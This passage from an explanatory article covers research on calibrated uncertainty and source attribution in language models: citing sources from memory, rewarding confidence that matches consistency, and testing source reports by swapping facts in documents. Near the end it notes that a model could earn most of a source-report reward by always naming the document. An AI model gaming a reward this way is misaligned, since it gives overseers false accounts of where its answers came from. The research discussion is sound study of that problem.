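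The same test shows why passive indexing fails. With more repetitions of the documents, the model could name the title for 74.6% of full documents, up from 27.0%, but for 6.0% of its own answers, down from 7.8%. It had learned to complete a familiar text with its title, which didn't help when the fact appeared in another form.

The method works only for documents in the collection, so the model needs more training to cite a new one from memory. The skill did transfer to documents in the collection whose questions had not appeared in the second stage.

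Huang and colleagues also trained a version that could use both its memory and search results. When the search results were good, the documents alone led to the right answer and memory alone to a wrong one on 38.6% of RepliQA questions. The combined version answered 75.6% of these correctly. When the results were mostly poor, memory alone led to the right answer and the documents alone to a wrong one on 22.0% of questions, and the combined version answered 58.2% of these correctly. It could therefore often choose the better source, but these figures don't show whether it cited the source it chose.

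### Rewarding confidence that matches consistency

Other methods train a model to express its uncertainty honestly, without stating its sources. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim for *faithful calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. If a model answers "Texas" to the rodeo question in nine runs out of ten, it is faithfully calibrated when it states 90% confidence in "Texas", even though the answer is wrong.

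The model gives a confidence score for each sentence of its response. The reward combines faithfulness with correctness, ordinary calibration and format. The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. Let $F_{\text{pred}}$ be its prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share of sentences whose score is close to the measured consistency. The quality of the prediction is

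$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Training compares several attempts at each question and makes the better ones more likely. If an attempt's faithfulness reward $f$ is above the attempts' average $\bar f$, the method multiplies its advantage, $f-\bar f$, by $1+Z$. Suppose an attempt is 0.2 above average and all its scores are faithful. If the model predicted this exactly, $Z$ is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicted that none would be faithful, $Z$ is 0 and the advantage stays at 0.2. The method doesn't change the advantage of below-average attempts, so a good prediction can't make up for unfaithful scores.

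The next table gives average results on ten question sets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score compares the consistency of the model's answers with their accuracy, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
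| Llama-3.1-8B, with self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

After training, both small models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which were given a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. The gains also carried over to new questions, as Qwen scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets although training used only 2,000 questions from one of them, a set of factual questions called PopQA. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements.

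Part of the benefit came from the choice of training questions. The researchers had the model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence, then used the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

Faithful confidence predicts accuracy only as well as the consistency it reflects. Llama's Brier score after training was 0.26, so the consistency of its answers was, on average, no better a guide to accuracy than always assuming 50%. A false document could make this worse. If a model copies the same wrong planet from a passage in every run, its answers are perfectly consistent, and the faithfulness reward favors a confidence near 100%.

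The reward doesn't depend on where an answer came from. The results are also broken down by question set, so they don't show whether confidence stays faithful when the same question comes with a document.

In a second stage, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the response to express the scores in words, using a choice of hedges for each score and details of the task. Human judges strongly preferred the resulting hedges to those from an earlier training method, and faithfulness hardly changed. But a phrase like "I think it's Idaho" is then the second model's wording of a score. Without separate information about the source, that model has no basis for choosing between "I recall" and "the article states".

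### What self-prediction training teaches

A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to assess its own knowledge, or might rely on a shortcut. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this in ten small open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training.

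Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the second uses confidence read from a probe on the models' internal activity, not from their words.

They then asked what the trained confidence was following. One candidate was accuracy. The other was *output consistency*, or how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not it is right. For a question with $M$ options, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them,

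$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

If a model assigns 95% probability to one wrong option out of four and divides the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is below 2% but its consistency is 0.82. Questions like this can be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident on questions it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But when Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, confidence resembled consistency more when the question was further from the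 training data.

Yax and colleagues compare a model's knowledge of its own consistency to first-person knowledge, and its knowledge of its accuracy to third-person knowledge. A model can assess its consistency on any question, and it learned to do this early in training. Its knowledge of its accuracy came later and resembles what an observer could learn from its past results on similar questions. Knowing its consistency is therefore a real form of self-assessment, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

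This matters for provenance because a new source also differs from the training data. A model that has learned how often it is right when answering from memory hasn't learned how often it is right when answering from search results. If the pattern holds, its confidence would depend on how strongly the results push it toward one answer, regardless of how reliable they are. The study didn't test this, and its questions came without documents.

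### A reward that ignores the source

Training that rewards correct answers and calibration doesn't require a model to identify the sources of its answers. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers from memory and 100 from documents, and bases its confidence only on whether it would give the same answer again.

| Would the model repeat the answer? | From memory | From documents | Correct, from either source | Stated confidence |
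|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 answers | 80 answers | 90% | 90% |
| No | 60 answers | 20 answers | 40% | 40% |

The model's confidence averages 60% for answers from memory and 80% for answers from documents, which exactly matches its accuracy for each. The model is calibrated within each source without using any information about the source.

Under the Brier reward that Xuan and colleagues tested, with $\lambda=1$, the model receives 0.55 per answer. The reward doesn't depend on which source the model names, so more training with this reward wouldn't correct a false citation.

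Rewarding calibration gives a model some reason to track the source of an answer when the source predicts accuracy in a way that consistency doesn't. Suppose misleading documents reduce the accuracy of the 80 repeatable document answers from 90% to 75%. A model that ignores the source does best by stating 80% for all 120 repeatable answers. A model that uses the source can state 90% for answers from memory and 75% for answers from documents, but this raises its reward by only 0.005 per answer. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model reports the source truthfully.

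### Rewarding a true source report

Rewarding a model for reporting its sources truthfully would require an independent test of where each answer came from. Counterfactual substitution could provide that test. During training, the model would answer a question and name its source, then answer again with the relevant fact changed in the document. It would earn a reward for naming the document only if its second answer matched the changed fact.

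A model could also earn most of this reward by always naming the document as its source. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, 92% of Qwen2.5-7B's decided claims followed the edited passage, so that answer would be right 92% of the time. The training questions would need to balance cases where the model follows the document with cases where it doesn't, including some where it ignores a document on the right subject. Otherwise the model could learn to name any document that mentions France.

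The clearest training cases would be those in which only one source could have supplied the answer, because substitution doesn't show which source the model used when two sources agreed. Researchers could train the model on encyclopedia passages and then test it on search results, program output and notes from a user, to check that it had learned more than what its training prompts look like.
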